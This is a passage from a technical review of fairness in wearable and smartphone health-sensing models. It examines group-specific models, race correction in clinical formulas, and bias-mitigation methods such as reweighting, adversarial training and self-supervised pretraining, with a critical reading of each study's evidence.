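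The model's AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.55 on people it had not seen. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthier person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models had done much better in small studies of people who were similar to one another, but *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* had already reported similarly poor predictions in large, mixed samples.

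The model often failed to rank people correctly across groups. When it compared a healthy unemployed person with a depressed person who was not unemployed, it ranked the pair correctly only 38% of the time. It tended to give higher scores to people who were older, poorer or out of work, and lower scores to those who were young, well paid or employed, whether or not they were depressed.

Adler and colleagues then checked how each behavior related to depression within each group, and found several reversals:

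| Behavior | Less depression among | More depression among |
|---|---|---|
| More phone use in the morning | people aged 18 to 25 | people aged 65 to 74 |
| More regular daily movement | employed people | people on disability |
| More varied locations | families earning $60,000 to $99,999 | families earning under $20,000 |
| More time in transit | insured people | uninsured people |

The model linked each behavior to risk in the same direction for everyone. It treated morning phone use as a sign of good health, so older people, who use their phones less in the morning, tended to get higher risk scores. The team suggests that moving around may be stressful for poorer people if it means traveling to claim benefits or, during the pandemic, to a job with a risk of infection.

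This is a plausible account of the failures, but the evidence for any one reversal is weak. Only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74, and only 43 were uninsured. The examples also come from hundreds of combinations of behavior and group, some of which would reverse by chance. The differences in scores were small too. After adjustment for other attributes, healthy unemployed people scored about 0.03 higher than healthy employed people on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores this close are easy to put in the wrong order. Adler and colleagues recommend building models for specific populations, but do not report testing any.

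### One model per country

Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) tested different models for different people in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*. They collected about 330,000 mood reports and matching phone data from 678 students in eight countries. The same circumstances accompanied different moods in different countries. Students in the UK were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones, while students in China and Denmark were alone more often for positive reports than for negative ones.

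For new users, a model trained on data from their own country was no better than one trained on data from all eight countries. The average AUC for telling negative moods from others was 0.51 for single-country models and 0.52 for the mixed model, which is close to guessing. Adding half of each test user's own reports to the training data raised the averages to 0.85 and 0.83. For a version with three moods, the paper reports 0.84 for single-country models but gives two figures for the mixed model, 0.79 in one table and 0.86 in another, so it is unclear which did better.

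*Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (Assi, Kun and colleagues, 2023) found a larger advantage for national models. It used phone data from 637 students to recognize 12 activities, such as studying, eating and shopping. The table shows AUCs for models trained on data from the user's own country and from the other four, with and without some of the user's labeled data.

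| Country | New user: own country | New user: other four | Own data added: own country | Own data added: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| UK | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For new users outside Italy, it made little difference whether the model was trained in their own country, and Danish students did better with the foreign model. National models performed clearly better once they included the user's own data. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, because the team cut every country's share of the mixed training set to the size of Paraguay's, and Italy and Mongolia lost the most data. But a model trained on the full data from all five countries also reached only about 0.71 with users' own data included, so mixing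 countries may also hurt performance.

Both studies probably overstate the gains from users' own data. In the mood study, students filed an average of about 17 reports a day, and the team balanced its split by person and mood, not by date. The training data therefore often included a report that the same person had made about an hour before the one being predicted, which is the same leak as in a random split of windows. Both studies also used baselines with an AUC of about 0.5. Predicting each person's usual mood or activity would have been a fairer baseline.

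### Adding the group as an input

The simplest way to adapt a model is to include each person's group as an input. Developers need this information for everyone in the training data and for every later user, but they can train on data from all the groups together. A new user gets an adapted prediction on the first day.

This can fail if the model is too simple. Take a logistic regression for the two age groups in the study of depression, where "older" is 1 for people aged 65 to 74 and 0 for people aged 18 to 25:

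log-odds of depression = b₀ + b₁ × phone use + b₂ × older + b₃ × phone use × older

Without the last term, b₂ can raise or lower every older person's risk, but more phone use still moves the risk in the same direction for both ages. The last term lets the direction differ by age. In Adler and colleagues' estimates, b₁ is −0.77 and the slope for older people is +0.60, so b₃ would be 1.37. One standard deviation more morning phone use then multiplies the odds of depression by 0.46 for younger people and by 1.8 for older people. Decision trees and neural networks can fit such reversals without a special term, but they need data from enough older people.

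Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for using group information, which they call fair use:

group's error with its own predictions ≤ group's error with a model that ignores groups

group's error with its own predictions ≤ group's error with any other group's predictions

People in the group would do better to withhold the information if the first condition fails, and to lie about it if the second fails. Developers can check both conditions by training one extra model.

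In one example, adding age and sex to a model for sleep apnea reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. It helped women under 30 but raised the error for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%, and for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. There were only 49 men under 30, so their increase amounts to one or two people. A broader result from six medical datasets, none of them from wearables, is more convincing. In four of them, the usual way of adding groups to a logistic regression significantly violated one of the conditions for at least one group.

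Someone who fits none of the listed groups has to leave the question blank or choose "other". Software can treat "other" as one more group, but its members may have too little in common for a model to learn anything consistent about them.

### A separate model for each group

Training a separate model for each group lets every relationship between inputs and outcomes differ between groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) describes a procedure for yes-or-no predictions. The developer trains several classifiers for each group, each giving positive predictions to a different number of people. The developer then picks one per group so that the combination minimizes a joint loss, a single score that can count unfairness between groups as well as errors.

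With a separate model for each group, new users can still get a prediction on their first day if they name their group, but each model learns from fewer people. If a team trained a separate depression model for the 22 participants aged 65 to 74 and kept a fifth of them for testing, it would have about 18 people to learn from. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that small groups also make it harder to guarantee that a gain will carry over to new people. The number of people their guarantee requires grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a benefit half as large takes about four times as many.

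In their experiments, separate models helped some groups and hurt others. Among patients with acute kidney injury, a separate model for Black women lowered the error in predicting deaths by 33 percentage points compared with a model that ignored groups. But the test set had only about 400 patients divided among six groups. In another dataset, separate models raised the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30.

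Transfer learning, which *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* recommends for small groups, borrows data from the others. A simple version of the idea averages a group's own estimate with the shared one:

estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × shared estimate, with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k sets how much its model borrows from the shared one, with smaller groups borrowing more. Suppose the older group's own slope for phone use is +0.60, the shared slope is −0.20 and k is 50. With 22 people, w is 0.31 and the combined slope is about 0.04. The estimate is steadier, but the reversal that justified a separate model has almost vanished.

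Separate models are also hard to assign to people who belong to two groups or move between them. A Mongolian student at a Danish university could reasonably get either country's model. Someone who loses a job would change models that day, although their habits may take months to change.

### Tuning a model to one person

Fitting the model to each person avoids these categories and doesn't require anyone's age, race or income. It extends the idea of a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate, from one measurement to the whole model. A developer can train a model on one person's data alone, though a neural network usually needs too much data for this, or fine-tune a shared model on the person's labeled examples.

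Labels for each user are hard to get. A new user has none, so an app has to rely on the shared model at first, and that model may be worst for the people who most need a different one. Meegahapola and colleagues point out that students reported few negative moods, so some users may provide no examples of the state the app is supposed to detect. People who seldom wear a device or answer its questions also benefit less from tuning, and wear time already differs between groups.

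Personalizing a model may greatly improve its score without making it much more useful. When Adler and colleagues tried personalized models, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.68, but repeating each participant's first questionnaire score as every later prediction gave more than 0.80. Most people's depression evidently changed little over the 16 weeks, so a personalized model can score well by learning who is usually depressed. The app would be useful only if it detected changes in a person's condition.

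Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, avoid the need for labels from the user. Their system first converts the person's earlier wristband recordings into lists of numbers, using a large network that other researchers had trained on general time series or speech. For each new minute of data, it finds the most similar earlier recordings from the same person and condenses them into one summary. The summary then adjusts the stress model's internal values:

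adjusted value = γ × original value + β

The system calculates γ and β from the summary, so the same signal can lead to different predictions for people with different histories. In a laboratory dataset of 15 people, accuracy rose by 3.9% over the same kind of model without personalization, close to what labeled tuning achieved. The system worked almost as well when it used only earlier recordings, as a real device would have to.

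Fifteen people are too few to show whether the method narrows gaps between groups. A new one-minute window also began every three seconds, so the "similar" recordings may often have been near copies of the current one. A harder and more realistic test would use recordings from the same person wearing the band again a week later.

### Objections to sorting people by group

A model fitted to a group can be accurate because it reproduces the group's disadvantages, as the step-goal model did when it gave people with diabetes only low goals. Group models can also conflict with the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, which could affect a fatigue sensor used to decide who may work a shift. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not set premiums by sex.

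A milder option is to keep one model and change only a group's cut-off, as Dang and colleagues did for depression. This helps when everyone in the group scores too low, but not when the model ranks the group's healthy members above its depressed ones, which a reversed relationship can cause.

### Race correction in medicine

Doctors have used group-specific formulas for decades. Race correction adjusts a patient's result according to their race, and the best-known example is in the formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more creatinine, the waste product that the test measures. In the United States, patients can generally begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant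 once their result falls to 20. A Black patient with an uncorrected result of 18 would have had a corrected result of about 21, and could not have started building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

Merid and Volpe object to treating race as biology and note that this correction came from small samples of Black patients in studies from the 1970s and 1990s. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) counts at least eight medical algorithms that have dropped race since 2020.

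Lung tests have been harder to change because there is no independent standard for what a person's lung function should be. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, with this equation, fewer Black patients and more White and Hispanic patients had normal results. Black patients whose results were reclassified as abnormal later lost lung function faster, which suggests that the old equations had hidden real disease. But the new equation is itself a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains.

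A lower result can entitle a veteran to disability payments, but it may also discourage a surgeon from removing a lung tumor. The US Department of Veterans Affairs paused its switch to the new equation over these two concerns. Vyas and Levy reply that the harm from the new equation is only predicted, while the old equations have already caused documented harm.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) provides the best counterexample. They predicted colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. A recorded family history raised the odds by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants, probably because their family records were less complete. A model without race gave the absence of a recorded family history the same weight for both groups. Adding race, with a term like b₃ above, raised the Black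 share of the higher-risk half from 66% to 74%, so more Black patients would have qualified for screening. Accuracy hardly changed, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Adjusting for race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney formula and at greater risk in the cancer model. Zink and colleagues warn that an adjustment may not help if the outcome the model learns to predict is biased, and atrial fibrillation may be such a case.

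### Should a heart monitor know the wearer's race?

Black Americans have more of the usual risk factors for atrial fibrillation than White Americans, but fewer diagnoses. In one US study, doctors had diagnosed it in 11.3% of White and 6.6% of Black participants after about 14 years, according to *Atrial fibrillation*, a review of its prevention. When researchers monitored 1,556 participants from that study with an ECG for 14 days, they found it about equally often in both groups. This suggests doctors had missed cases in Black patients, though *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* cites other monitoring studies that did not find equal rates.

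*Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* (Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues, 2024) compared insurance records for the general population with those of people who had just had a stroke, whom doctors normally check for atrial fibrillation. Among the stroke patients, 32% of White patients had atrial fibrillation, compared with 24 to 25% of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. (The abstract lists these figures in the wrong order, but its comparisons show which group each belongs to.) For Asian and Hispanic patients, but not for Black patients, the gap with White patients was much smaller than in the general population. Missed diagnoses may therefore explain part of the difference for Asian and Hispanic patients, while the question remains open for Black patients.

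If a developer trained a watch's model on diagnoses and included race, the model would learn a starting risk of 11.3% for White wearers and 6.6% for Black wearers. If a stretch of irregular pulse is ten times as likely in someone with fibrillation as in someone without it, the same recording gives a White wearer a 56% chance of having the condition and a Black wearer a 41% chance. A watch that sends an alert above 50% would warn only the White wearer. If the true rates are equal, this difference arises because doctors missed more cases among Black patients.

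The model with race would satisfy Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions despite this problem, because it would predict diagnoses more accurately for both groups. To detect the problem, the developer would need test data from people who all wore an ECG, whether or not a doctor suspected anything.

Merid and Volpe go further and say that pulse sensors already contain "a subtle form of race correction", because clinicians must allow for poor readings on dark skin. This stretches the term, since a sensor that loses the pulse needs a different fix from a formula that multiplies a result by 1.16. The cancer study suggests a useful step, giving the model a measure of how reliable its inputs are. A watch can measure how clear the pulse signal is in each window without using anyone's race. Developers would still need to record race in their tests to check whether the watch misses more cases in one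 group, and Suriyakumar and colleagues advise telling participants that their race will be used only for this.

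## Do standard bias-mitigation methods work on sensor data?

In their review of IMWUT papers, Yfantidou and colleagues found that three out of four papers that compared groups applied no bias mitigation, even when their models were biased. They attribute this partly to a lack of concern about unfairness and partly to the kind of work the journal publishes, since people building an early prototype mostly want to show that it works at all.

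That leaves about 22 of the 89 papers, and some of their mitigation steps are modest, such as recruiting both healthy and ill people to test a breathing monitor. The most useful evidence comes from a few experiments that measured a gap between groups before and after mitigation, but the experiments with body-worn sensors are small.

### Balancing and reweighting the data

The simplest repair is to train on equal amounts of data from each group. One team in the review did this for a system that recognizes speech from the vibrations a phone's accelerometer picks up, and narrowed the effect of gender differences in voices. (The team wanted to show that an app could eavesdrop on calls, so equal performance was not obviously good news for women.)

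*Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation* (Rahman, Lim and Chung, 2025) tested balancing men and women in the training data more systematically. Twelve men and ten women wore 12 motion sensors and carried boxes of 4.5, 13.6 and 22.7 kg along a corridor, and models estimated the box's weight from how each person walked. The researchers varied the training data from 90% men to 90% women and tested the models on people who were not in the training data.

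Balancing the data between men and women worked for two of the four ordinary models. When 90% of the data came from men, the average error of a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts from the most similar training examples, was 1.49 kg higher for women than for men. With equal shares, the gap was no longer significant for this model or for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But a support vector machine and a neural network still did significantly better on women.

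*Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) found that gaps in detection between men and women remained even when the data were balanced by both sex and diagnosis. It suggests that the disease may affect men's and women's speech differently, and that recording conditions and severity may also matter. Balancing the data by sex and diagnosis cannot correct for any of these factors.

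Reweighting keeps all the data but makes some examples count for more. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes a common version, which gives each training example a weight based on its group and its outcome. The usual formula is

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Suppose a cough detector has 800 recordings of adults, 400 of them coughs, and 200 of children, 40 of them coughs. Each recording of a child's cough gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.44 / 0.04 = 2.2, and each of the other recordings of children gets 0.7. After weighting, coughs make up 44% of both groups' data, so the model no longer learns that a sound from a child is probably not a cough. But the children's recordings still have only a fifth of the total weight, because the formula equalizes the groups' cough rates, not their sizes.

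*FairReweighing* (2025) extends the method to models that output a number, such as a breathing rate. It replaces the counts with estimates of how densely each group's values cluster around a given number. Tests on sensor streams are hard to find, though. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched for good weights on eleven public datasets and found that the benefit depended strongly on which fairness measure they targeted.

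### Artificial signals and normalized features

A team can also generate the recordings it lacks. *AFairDNet* (Chhabria, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to recognize emotions from several body sensors, then used a generator to produce signals of the kinds on which the model performed poorly. These made up only about 1.4% of the training data, and accuracy was 1.5 to 3% higher than with competing methods. But higher accuracy doesn't show that any gap between groups narrowed. A generator can only imitate its training data, so artificial signals for a group with two members in that data may be variations on those two people's signals. The IMWUT review recommends artificial data for filling in missing groups but warns that nobody has rigorously checked the fairness of such generators.

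Normalizing rescales each measurement by what is usual for the person's group or body:

normalized value = (value − group average) / group standard deviation

One system in the review used vibrations to recognize how people were traveling, and it performed better after its developers normalized the features by gender and physique. Normalizing makes sense when body size affects the signal but is unrelated to what the system predicts. It can do harm when the difference between groups is relevant to the prediction. Suppose older people walk at 0.9 m/s on average and younger people at 1.3, with the same spread. After normalizing by age, an average older walker looks the same as an average younger one. If walking below 1 m/s is risky at any age, normalizing has removed the information a fall-risk model needs to identify the average older walker as at risk.

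### Hiding the group from the model

Some training methods try to remove the group from what a network learns. Rahman and colleagues built a network with two parallel parts. One learned features for estimating the weight of the box and the other learned features for guessing the carrier's sex. Training minimized

reconstruction error + β₁ × prediction error + β₂ × leakage

Reconstruction error measures how much the signal rebuilt from the network's features differs from the original, and leakage measures how much either part reveals about the other's task. The β values weight each term. The separated features are called a disentangled representation, and in use the system ignores the part that encodes sex.

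The average error was 3.42 kg, down from 4.17 kg for a similar network without the separation. The gap between the sexes shrank but did not disappear. Women still had significantly larger errors when the training data were 90% male, and men did when the data were 70% female.

Accuracy and fairness could improve together in this experiment because everyone carried the same three boxes, so a person's sex did not help predict the right answer. In a warehouse where men usually carry the heavier boxes, a model that ignored sex would lose useful information, although it would also be less likely to underestimate the load when a woman carried a heavy box.

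*Evidence for Phenotype-Driven Disparities in Freezing of Gait Detection* (Odonga, Esper and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of bias-mitigation methods on wearable data. Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people suddenly cannot step forward, and it often causes falls. The team used motion recordings from 145 patients in four datasets and compared groups by sex, age, years since diagnosis and type of freezing (tremulous, in which the legs tremble, or akinetic, in which they hardly move).

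The table shows the average change from each repair. F1 is averaged over freezing and normal movement. The parity ratio is the disparate impact ratio with the lower rate as the numerator. The odds ratio here is the smaller of two such ratios, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. Both the parity ratio and the odds ratio equal 1 when the groups' rates are equal.

| Repair | F1 | Parity ratio | Odds ratio |
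|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | −0.011 | −0.126 | +0.063 |
| Adversarial training | −0.014 | +0.002 | −0.018 |
| Pretraining on other freezing datasets | +0.020 | +0.037 | +0.045 |
| Pretraining on UK Biobank | +0.015 | +0.027 | −0.005 |
| Pretraining on a US health survey | −0.074 | +0.159 | +0.131 |

In adversarial training, a second network (the adversary) tries to guess the group, and at each step the first network's settings change by

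g − (the part of g that points along h) − α × h

where g is the change that would most improve the detection of freezing, h is the change that would most help the adversary, and α sets how strongly to work against it. On average this achieved almost nothing.

The averages hide opposite results across datasets for the type of freezing. In the largest dataset (62 patients), the gap in true positive rates fell from 23 to 12 percentage points, while F1 hardly changed. In another dataset, where only 3% of the freezing was akinetic, the gap grew from 19 to 31 points, probably because the adversary had so few akinetic examples to learn from.

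### What gets lost

In adversarial training, the adversary can predict a person's group from any feature that differs between groups, including medically useful ones. In the walking example, speed predicts age, so the training would push the network to discard speed, and its predictions would get worse for the older people who fall most often.

The freezing detector is an extreme case because the trembling that distinguishes one type of freezing is also one of the clearest signs that a patient is freezing. Odonga and colleagues defined tremulous freezing as an episode with more movement at 3 to 8 cycles per second than at slower rates. Training a network to hide the type of freezing can therefore lead it to ignore the trembling.

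Akinetic freezing has the opposite problem, because it produces motion-sensor readings much like those from standing still. *Where Does EEG Help Wearable Freezing of Gait Detection?* (2026) tested a detector on one group of patients and found an AUC of 0.90 overall but 0.46, no better than guessing, for the quarter of the data with the least movement. The remedy was to add a sensor rather than change the training method. EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, raised the AUC for that quarter by 0.42. Only four of these patients had freezing episodes, but the improvement appeared in all four.

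Other teams take the opposite approach and use group information to train the network. The IMWUT review describes an activity recognizer trained with a combined loss to recognize the activity, the person and the person's gender. A radar system for sleep also learned from people with severe sleep apnea, whose more informative signals helped correct its estimates of sleep stages. This approach keeps physiological information in the model but doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups. Similarly, giving depression detectors a student's first-generation status closed one gap and opened others.

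### Separate thresholds and corrected readings

In Odonga and colleagues' experiment, using separate thresholds for each group made error rates more equal but detection rates less equal. In the largest dataset, the odds ratio for age (error rates) rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the parity ratio (detection rates) fell from 0.68 to 0.19. The two measures can conflict when one group freezes more often than another, but such a steep fall suggests that thresholds chosen on some patients did not work well for others.

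This was also a poor test of the method, because the team tried separate thresholds only on its weakest model, a random forest. On one dataset, where 5% of the data was freezing, this model had an F1 of 0.51, while a detector that never reported freezing would have scored 0.49.

*Where Does EEG Help Wearable Freezing of Gait Detection?* provides better evidence that thresholds matter. When the researchers trained a detector on one group of patients and tested it on another, it misclassified 99.7% of voluntary stops as freezing. The training data contained no labeled voluntary stops, so the detector had learned to classify still legs as freezing. The same detector reached an F1 of 0.89 with a threshold chosen for each patient. Choosing such a threshold normally requires labeled recordings from that patient, which a clinic could collect but a watch retailer could not.

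Correcting a sensor's reading is often a better option than moving a threshold. The IMWUT review describes a wearable that measures skin tone with light and uses it, together with the type of device, to correct oxygen readings. In its simplest form, such a correction is

corrected reading = reading − usual excess for this skin tone and device

If an oximeter usually reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin, the correction lowers a reading of 95% to 93.5%, which is low enough that the NHS advises seeking medical help. Readings on light skin don't change, so improving accuracy for one group doesn't reduce it for another. The device also needs no record of the wearer's race. The review reports that the correction reduced errors related to skin tone but gives no figures.

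Some blood pressure monitors correct for differences between individual wearers. One in the review takes a single reference measurement from each wearer and uses it to adjust how much each feature of the signal counts for that person.

### Equality by making things worse

Suppose a fall detector catches 90% of younger people's falls and 70% of older people's. Ignoring some of the younger group's alerts would close the gap by lowering that group's rate to 70%. This is called leveling down, and it would leave more of younger people's falls undetected without making older people any safer.

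Training a model to satisfy a fairness constraint can hurt the group the constraint is meant to help. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a skin cancer model with a 13% gap in AUC between younger and older patients. The usual constraints narrowed the gap but lowered the AUC for both age groups. Tan and colleagues therefore require that no group do worse than it would with a model trained without such constraints. This requirement resembles the first of Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions for using group information.

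Their method trains a separate model for each group and compares it with the shared model on data held back from training. In the version that protects the worst-off group, each group gets whichever model did better. They tested it on eye, skin and chest images and on photographs of faces, and report that it narrowed gaps between groups without harming any group. With sensor data, the comparison would often be based on a handful of people per group.

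The only mitigation method that reached the four-fifths threshold in Odonga and colleagues' study was a large model pretrained on a US health survey, and it did so in only one dataset. There, all four parity ratios rose above 0.8, but F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.56. Flipping a coin for every window would give equal detection rates in all groups and an F1 of about 0.48, so the gain in parity may be a case of leveling down.

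The team suggests that because the survey's participants were diverse, the model learned features that work for everyone but fewer that are specific to freezing. A simpler explanation is that the model received only the overall strength of the acceleration, without its direction, and the team retrained only its last layer. On recordings made in patients' homes, the same model improved the ratios without losing accuracy, but its F1 was only 0.59.

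### Training on other patients first

Pretraining on other freezing datasets was the only method that improved all three averages in the table. The team first trained the networks on data from patients at other sites, then adjusted the later layers using data from the patients of interest. For one network, F1 on the home recordings rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and the odds ratio for age rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

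The choice of pretraining data mattered, and most results got slightly worse when the networks were pretrained on data from only ten patients. The averages in the table also leave out the random forest, for which this kind of pretraining lowered both ratios. The abstract reports p-values below 0.01 for the fairness gains, but a one-sided comparison of four pairs of datasets cannot give a p-value below 0.06. The reported values presumably come from treating two networks tested on the same patients as separate evidence.

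All the ratios in this study also depend on which patients landed in which test set. The smallest dataset had three women among its ten patients, and the team split it into three test sets, so each comparison by sex involved one woman and two or three men. If that woman froze half as often as the men, even a perfect detector would have a parity ratio of 0.5. Some of the apparent bias therefore comes from how the patients were split, and the 0.8 threshold may be out of reach for any detector. The changes from one repair to another are more informative than the ratios themselves, but an improvement of 0.04 is small compared with this much noise.

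### Self-supervised pretraining

The methods so far learn from labels, which may be biased. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use labels. In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) tested whether it makes a model fairer. They pretrained a network to represent two altered copies of each recording alike, with the signal rescaled or inverted. They then trained it further with labels while keeping some of its layers fixed, and compared it with a similar network trained with labels throughout.

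| Data | People | Task | AUC, labels only | AUC, pretrained | Deviation from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (intensive care records) | 18,100 | death in hospital | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 to 0.21 |
| MESA (wrist movement and light) | 1,817 | asleep or awake | 0.830 | 0.811 | no significant change |
| GLOBEM (phones and Fitbits) | 497 | depression | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 to 0.17 |

An earlier version, *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data*, is the source of a widely quotable result, a 27% increase in fairness for a 1% loss in performance. It used only the intensive care data. The 1% is the fall in AUC from 0.839 to 0.829. The 27% refers to

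deviation from parity = |1 − (error rate of one group / error rate of another)|

averaged over the attributes the team compared. This fell from 0.125 to 0.095, which is actually a drop of 24%. In other words, the groups' error rates differed by about 12.5% before and 9.5% after. The later version averaged five other ratios, including disparate impact and the ratio of false negative rates, and on the same intensive care data the improvement was 13%. The size of the gain thus depends heavily on the measure. The deviation also treats mirror-image gaps differently, since a ratio of 2 deviates by 1 and a ratio of 0.5 by only 0.5.

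Much of the gain looks like leveling down. In the intensive care data, the pretrained model had a lower AUC for 13 of the 15 groups. The AUC for Black patients fell from 0.762 to 0.759, but the overall AUC fell further, so the gap between them shrank from 0.077 to 0.070. For depression, the AUC fell from 0.651 to 0.524 for White students and rose only from 0.501 to 0.514 for women. It fell from 0.613 to 0.323 for disabled students, though there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. Most groups ended up near 0.5, so their AUCs were similar mainly because the model could hardly detect depression in any of them.

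Of the three datasets, the sleep data most closely represent an ordinary wearable with a working model, and on them pretraining did not improve fairness and slightly reduced accuracy. The results also depended on which layers the team kept fixed. Fixing only the middle layer gave the best compromise, but someone with a new dataset would have to search for the right choice again.

Pretraining may help more when labels are scarce. In the intensive care data, once each ethnic group had about 40 labeled examples, the pretrained model became fairer sooner than the ordinary one. Sensing teams often have few labels, so this effect is worth testing on wearable data.

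### Large wearable models

Companies and universities now pretrain models on recordings from tens of thousands of people or more, and other developers adapt these models to particular tasks. Odonga and colleagues tested two such models for fairness. One was pretrained on 700,000 days of wrist movement from about 100,000 UK Biobank participants. It slightly improved F1 and the parity ratio for freezing of gait, but the parity ratio between tremulous and akinetic freezing rose by only 0.002. Few of the participants can have had freezing of gait, so the model had few examples of the rarer type to learn from.

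Researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, trained the model SensorWM on wearable data from 96,957 people (Lee, Esmaeilpour et al., 2026). It forecasts how measurements such as resting heart rate would change over several weeks if someone walked or slept more, and a coaching system uses the forecasts to write 12-week plans. The paper describes the participants by age, sex and body mass index. Its table of participants does not include race or skin tone, although the heart rates come from optical sensors.

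A fairness test has to compare a model's errors between groups of participants. Describing the participants or adjusting for their attributes doesn't do this. Lee and colleagues found that their wearable-based health score improved predictions of heart and metabolic disease beyond what age, sex and body mass index could predict. But 71% of the people in this analysis were women, so the average could have improved even if the score did little for men. Their main accuracy figure for SensorWM, an R² of 0.664, also covers everyone together. A developer who wanted to use the model for older men with obesity would need the forecast error for that group.

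### Software for finding and reducing bias

Several free toolkits, including Fairlearn, AIF360 and Aequitas, offer ready-made fairness measures and bias-mitigation methods. The IMWUT review finds them poorly suited to time series, especially when a model chooses among several activities or outputs a number, and reports that Fairlearn and AIF360 lack measures designed for numerical outputs. This is only partly true of Fairlearn, whose MetricFrame tool can calculate almost any measure separately for each group, including the average error in heart rate estimates. Fairlearn can also train a model under bounded group loss.

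The toolkits work well enough once a team has turned its recordings into separate yes-or-no predictions. Odonga and colleagues divided each patient's movements into windows of a few seconds, then used Fairlearn to compute their ratios. But predictions and group labels don't show which windows came from the same patient, so the analyst still has to split and resample the data by person. Otherwise the software can return a ratio that looks precise for a group with only one woman.

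## Can fairness be pursued when demographic data are missing or stay on the device?

Toolkits such as Fairlearn can't calculate a gap between groups without a record of who belongs to which group. Many sensing teams lack this record, sometimes for good reasons. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, point out that EU data protection law allows organizations to collect attributes such as race only with explicit consent and suitable safeguards. They add that members of stigmatized groups may give false answers if they don't trust those safeguards. A team that does ask also takes on sensitive records that could leak.

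### What the signals give away

Sensor signals carry traces of sex, age and weight, so someone with the data may be able to infer these traits even if users were never asked about them. With the invented step counts used earlier, which average 7,000 a day for men and 6,000 for women, someone who guesses "man" whenever a day's count exceeds 6,500 will be right 57% of the time, which is little better than chance. But a watch also records walking rhythm, resting heart rate, sleep and arm movement. If ten such measurements were independent and each differed between the sexes by half a standard deviation, combining them would raise the accuracy to 79%.

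A team could audit its model with guesses like these, but they would blur the result. If the guesses are right 80% of the time for both sexes, the groups are equal in size and wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's own errors, then

measured gap = (2 × 0.8 − 1) × true gap = 0.6 × true gap

A real difference of 10 percentage points would look like 6. In practice the errors in inferring sex are probably related to the errors in the system's results, since a woman who moves like the men in the training data is more likely both to be taken for a man and to get accurate results. The team would also have inferred the sex of people who may have chosen not to state it.

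### Looking for high error instead of groups

Fairness without demographics means reducing disparities without knowing which group anyone belongs to. Most methods assume that if a model works badly for a group, that group's training examples will have high loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

One approach protects the people whose data the model handles worst, without needing to know which group they belong to. The developer chooses a share ρ, such as 10%, and trains the model to minimize the average loss on the ρ of examples with the highest loss. If a group makes up at least ρ of the training data, its average loss cannot be higher than the average being minimized. Smaller groups have no such guarantee, and lowering ρ to include them makes training depend on a few unusual recordings. Sharma, Roy and Salekin (2024) note in *CurvFed*, a paper on training across many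 devices, that choosing ρ requires prior knowledge or extensive tuning.

Adversarial reweighting, which Preethi Lahoti and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a second network to weight the training examples. This network gives more weight to regions of the data where the model's loss is high, without inferring anyone's group, while the model is trained to reduce the weighted loss. Roy, Sharma and Salekin (2024), in *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI*, warn that the method can make training unstable and often lowers overall accuracy.

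Other methods try to find the hidden groups explicitly. Just Train Twice trains a model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Another method clusters the examples within each label and trains a model to improve on the cluster where it performs worst. It might separate shuffling from striding among windows labeled "walking".

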